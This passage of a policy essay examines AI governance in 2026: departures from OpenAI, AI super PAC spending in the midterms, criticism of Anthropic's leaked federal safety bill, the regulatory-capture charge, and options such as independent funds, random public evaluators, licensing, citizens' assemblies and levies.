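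Senior people have been leaving OpenAI too. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, left. Bakalar had been there less than a year. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Altman had told staff to cut back on "side quests".

The closure of OpenAI's AGI Readiness team probably matters more for society's readiness than the dispute over the company's Preparedness team. The Preparedness team studied OpenAI's models, while Brundage's AGI Readiness team also asked whether the world could cope with them. OpenAI still does some of this work, for example in its reports on research acceleration. But a hospital or a labour ministry can't rely on that work in its planning, because OpenAI may close the team doing it at any time.

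Anthropic has also revised its promises. In AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, Sarah Myers West describes its original responsible scaling policy as effectively a pledge to stop building more capable models if it couldn't ensure they were safe. Her colleague Heidy Khlaaf thinks the company has dropped a "veneer of safety". That seems too harsh for a company that has since postponed a training run, but the postponement was voluntary.

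### What they say and what they pay for

A company's lobbying is a better guide than its essays to which rules it would accept. The AI industry spent heavily on the 2026 US elections, mostly through super PACs, political groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

The largest network, Leading the Future, planned to spend $125 million to elect politicians who favour lighter regulation. In February, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, a rival group that supports candidates who want safety rules (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety*, 2026). According to Stan's *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026), the better-funded side aims to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them.

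*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) presents The Intercept's analysis of federal filings, which Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future, OpenAI-Linked Super PAC Network, Held Back* (2026) summarises. The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, and $21.3 million of that (42%) went on supporting or opposing Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act. Bores was running for Congress and lost to Micah Lasher in June. The Intercept also found that Leading the Future had sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

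After that the network became more cautious. By 26 October it had spent only $7.4 million on the general election, though it had recently reported $34 million in hand. Most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed then lost, including their biggest general-election bet, in South Carolina (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. The group has an interest in saying so, and voters had many other concerns, but the spending didn't get donors the Congress they wanted.

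Much of Leading the Future's money came from an OpenAI executive and investors in OpenAI rather than from the company itself, which has called for legal duties to track recursive self-improvement. But a state legislator who proposes such a duty might reasonably fear those donors. OpenAI's own lobbying has been mixed. Munis (2026) reported in April that OpenAI was backing an Illinois bill to limit developers' liability for AI catastrophes, while Anthropic backed an opposing bill. Both companies later endorsed another Illinois bill, SB 315, which requires outside audits of whether the largest developers follow their own safety policies. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* takes the endorsements as a sign that neither company expected the audits to be much of a burden.

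Anthropic's spending fits its public statements more closely. In 2024 it cautiously supported SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed, and the next year it endorsed the less strict SB 53. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic split with other technology companies over a bill that would require developers to hire independent evaluators every four months.

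### Anthropic's leaked bill

Anthropic had been circulating a confidential draft of a federal AI safety law in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), evaluators, whom the developer could pay, would report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department would then have to persuade a federal court to block the model, and no other agency could suspend it.

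Safety advocates compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that a Republican and a Democrat had introduced in July, and found it weaker. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, lists the main objections:

- Evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.
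- The court would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. It would have to weigh the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", pointed out that it didn't tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model on sale.
- The draft would override several state laws, including California's SB 53, and stop states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. But it gave the department no power to set standards later, so only Congress could tighten the rules.

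Calvin concluded that blocking a dangerous model would probably become harder. Hashim did find some provisions, including those on company security and automated AI research, better than the FRONTIER Act's.

Anthropic at first defended the draft as sensible policy that it had been advocating since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Within days Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said congressional offices had asked what Anthropic's ideas would look like as a bill, and that the draft didn't contain everything the company wanted. He called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and said Anthropic would revise it. He said the damage thresholds came from California law, but accepted that it was probably time to reconsider them. He still supported a role for the courts, because the power to halt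 a model is substantial and a government could abuse it.

He has a point about abuse. The Trump administration had restricted foreign access to one of Anthropic's models in June, so the company had experienced this kind of government power itself. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) also takes the danger seriously but thinks a government must be able to stop a model first and argue in court afterwards, since some AI disasters would be permanent. That is the better order for a model that might escape or help someone make a pathogen. A wrongly blocked company would lose some weeks of revenue, for which the law could compensate it.

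Six weeks after the leak, Amodei's principles for legislation included licensed testers who could block training as well as release. On 7 December he admitted that Anthropic shouldn't have presented the draft as a complete bill and that its clauses on state law were too broad. 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026), a Chinese news article that translates his post, reports that he now wants federal rules mainly to set a minimum that states can exceed. He denied that Anthropic had ever given up on strict regulation, and said it would soon be clear that the company supports what it says it supports.

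Public criticism changed Anthropic's position substantially in less than two months, but the critics could respond only because somebody leaked the draft. If it had stayed confidential, some version of it might have reached a committee before anyone outside Congress and the company had read it.

### Even a company that keeps its word

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) responds to Amodei's call for a slowdown. Dave Karpf, who studies the politics of technology, believes that Amodei has a conscience and means what he says, but thinks this is beside the point. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares and has told investors about a potential market of $30 trillion, and Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". His proposals would make rivals adopt tests that Anthropic already runs and can revise if they become inconvenient. Karpf would rather have the government enforce the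 law against AI companies than have them help design the rules.

Karpf is especially doubtful about embedded evaluators. Bank supervisors can do their job because a government sends them and can impose large fines. Evaluators at Anthropic would sit beside people whose entry-level jobs pay about $400,000. If the evaluators have the same skills but earn a fifth of that, Karpf expects them to apply for those jobs eventually. If they earn as much, he suspects the money will come from people who have invested in Anthropic. He compares the arrangement to Enron and its accountants, Arthur Andersen, who approved Enron's misleading books before the company collapsed in 2001.

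Karpf wrote this ten weeks before Amodei proposed giving the government and licensed testers the power to block training, so it's no longer fair to say Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. Karpf's worry about who drafts the rules has held up better. The leaked bill came out a month later.

Most of Karpf's argument is about conflicts of interest, but a company without one can still make decisions for people who have no say in them. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic decided which organisations, about 200 in all, could use its best model to find flaws in their software. It chose sensibly, as far as anyone can tell, but a hospital that wasn't on the list had nobody to appeal to, and its patients couldn't vote out the people who drew up the list.

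A company doesn't need such authority to publish its test results or pay into a fund it doesn't control, but it needs much more justification to decide who gets protection first, how long everyone else has to prepare, or which dangers count. Khlaaf argues that Anthropic has always worried too much about future catastrophes and too little about the errors and fraud that affect people now. She may be wrong, but in a democracy Anthropic's management shouldn't be the one to set those priorities.

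### The charge of regulatory capture

Trump's adviser David Sacks distrusts Anthropic for nearly the opposite reason. He accuses it of seeking regulatory capture, in which a regulator ends up serving the industry it is supposed to control. In his view, Anthropic is using fear of AI to get strict rules that only a company like Anthropic could easily follow, which would shut out start-ups and open-weight models. He thinks "a DMV for AI", named after the American offices that license drivers, would make models queue for approval and hold the United States back against China. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, reports the exchange that followed.

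Amodei replied that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow frontier companies and favour smaller competitors, usually by exempting companies whose revenue or training spending is below a certain level. The exemptions matter because a fixed cost takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. A hypothetical law that cost every developer $10 million a year would take 10% of the revenue of a start-up that earns $100 million, but only 0.015% of Anthropic's $65 billion. If the law applied only above $500 million in revenue, as the heaviest duties in SB 53 do, it would cost no company more than 2% of its revenue.

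Kahn adds that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, although big chains probably find the rules easier to follow. The comparison counters the claim that regulation destroys competition, but it does little to address the worry about queues, because a restaurant doesn't need a new inspection each time it changes the menu.

The leaked draft counts against Sacks's theory. A company trying to burden its rivals with regulation would be unlikely to propose unlicensed evaluators and a government that needs a court's permission. The draft looks more like a company's attempt to protect itself from a government it had reason to fear. Companies can also capture regulation by keeping rules weak, so the super PACs that want to block state laws might give Sacks as much reason for concern as Anthropic does.

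### Institutions, and the companies' best reply

Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists on 30 October 2026 that many of the ethical principles for AI are already known, but that the world lacks institutions, especially international ones, to put them into practice (Catholic World News, *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*, 2026). The White House commitments had this problem, since their principles were sound but nobody had the job of checking compliance. Karpf and Sacks mostly pass over the international side of the problem. A clinic in Manila has no more say over the US Congress than over Anthropic, so even an excellent American law would leave most of the world's people out of the decision. But international institutions take years to negotiate, and the clinic may need protection as soon as next spring.

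Amodei has called the public's hostility to AI "a crisis of trust", and he thinks companies can end it only by delivering real benefits such as curing cancer. Those benefits would be wonderful, but they wouldn't give a company authority, just as curing cancer wouldn't entitle a drug company to run the health service.

The companies' better reply is that somebody had to act. In April 2026 no public body was ready to decide who should get Mythos Preview, and waiting for one would have left the flaws in place. A passer-by may direct traffic after a crash, but she shouldn't still be doing it a month later or take money to let some drivers go first. Similarly, an emergency justifies a company's decisions only while nobody with a better claim can make them, and a company that relies on this reply should be helping to build whatever will replace it in that role.

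### Separating the work from the interest

There are several ways to let developers contribute money and knowledge without letting them run society's preparations.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Independent fund | Developers, through gifts | Trustees, if the donors really give up control |
| Public evaluators | Taxpayers | Officials, within the law |
| Licensing | Applicants, through fees, or taxpayers | A regulator, subject to the courts |
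| Citizens' assembly | Usually the government | Randomly chosen citizens advise and legislators decide |
| Levy | Every developer above a set size | Legislators set the rate and public bodies spend the money |

**Independent funds** can do honest work with an industry's money, depending on who picks the projects. In 1954, American tobacco companies set up a research body that promised to investigate whether smoking was dangerous. It helped them spread doubt for decades, until a legal settlement with the states closed it in the late 1990s. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, has received roughly half its money from vehicle makers and half from the US Environmental Protection Agency since 1980, and neither chooses its findings. In 2000 it confirmed two disputed studies linking fine particles to early death, although the vehicle industry had hoped for a different result.

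Anthropic has committed some of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, whose stake increases as the company grows and could eventually provide a great deal of money. But while the fund holds those shares, it loses money whenever it pays for research that damages Anthropic. It would be more independent if it sold them and invested the money elsewhere.

**Public evaluators** already exist in Britain and the United States, where government institutes test frontier models before release, though largely with the developers' cooperation. Evidence on who should pay evaluators comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes an experiment in which some factories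 instead got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central pool and knew that someone might repeat the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

The auditors in the experiment were still private firms, so Congress could apply the lesson without creating a large agency. It could have the Commerce Department assign evaluators to developers at random and pay them from a common pool. That would address Bullock's concern about cheap audits and part of Karpf's concern about salaries. It may work less well for AI at first, because very few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, and a random choice among three of them would still be fairly predictable.

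**Licensing** gives a public body the most power, because a developer can't release a model until the regulator agrees. American drug regulation shows that licensing can protect people and that the queues Sacks fears depend partly on the regulator's funding. After Congress let the Food and Drug Administration charge companies fees in 1992, it hired more reviewers and approved drugs considerably faster. But the US aviation regulator left much of the work of certifying the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, and 346 people died in two crashes in 2018 and 2019. An AI regulator would be tempted to delegate in the same way, because most of the experts work for the developers.

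**Citizens' assemblies** suit questions of value, such as how much delay people would accept in return for more safety, but would be useless for finding a flaw in a training process. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens and a chairwoman recommended legalising abortion in 2017, and two thirds of voters agreed in a referendum the next year. The 150 members of France's climate assembly made 149 proposals, but the government weakened or dropped many of them, and the members later rated its response 3.3 out of 10. An assembly has influence only if somebody has to act on its recommendations. In 2023, Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans what principles an AI model should follow and trained an experimental model on the results, but it chose the question and did not have to act on the answers.

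**Levies** make contributions compulsory. British gambling companies used to make voluntary payments towards research and treatment for addiction, and some paid as little as £1 a year. In April 2025 the government replaced these donations with a levy of 0.1% to 1.1% of what gambling companies keep after paying winnings, and public bodies now decide how to spend most of the money. It's too early to say whether people with gambling addictions are better off.

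At July's rate of revenue, a 1% levy on OpenAI and Anthropic alone would bring in $1 billion a year, more than RAISE US has raised to spend over several years. Every large developer would pay the same rate, so those willing to contribute wouldn't lose ground to those that aren't. However, a government that came to depend on the money, as some finance ministries do on tobacco duty, might become reluctant to slow the industry down.

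A levy or a licensing system needs a law, which could take years, but companies could separate themselves from their evaluators to some extent without Congress. Anthropic chooses its own embedded evaluators. Besides METR, it is in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. Anthropic could let a government institute choose them instead, and OpenAI could do the same. The companies would mainly give up control over who evaluates them.
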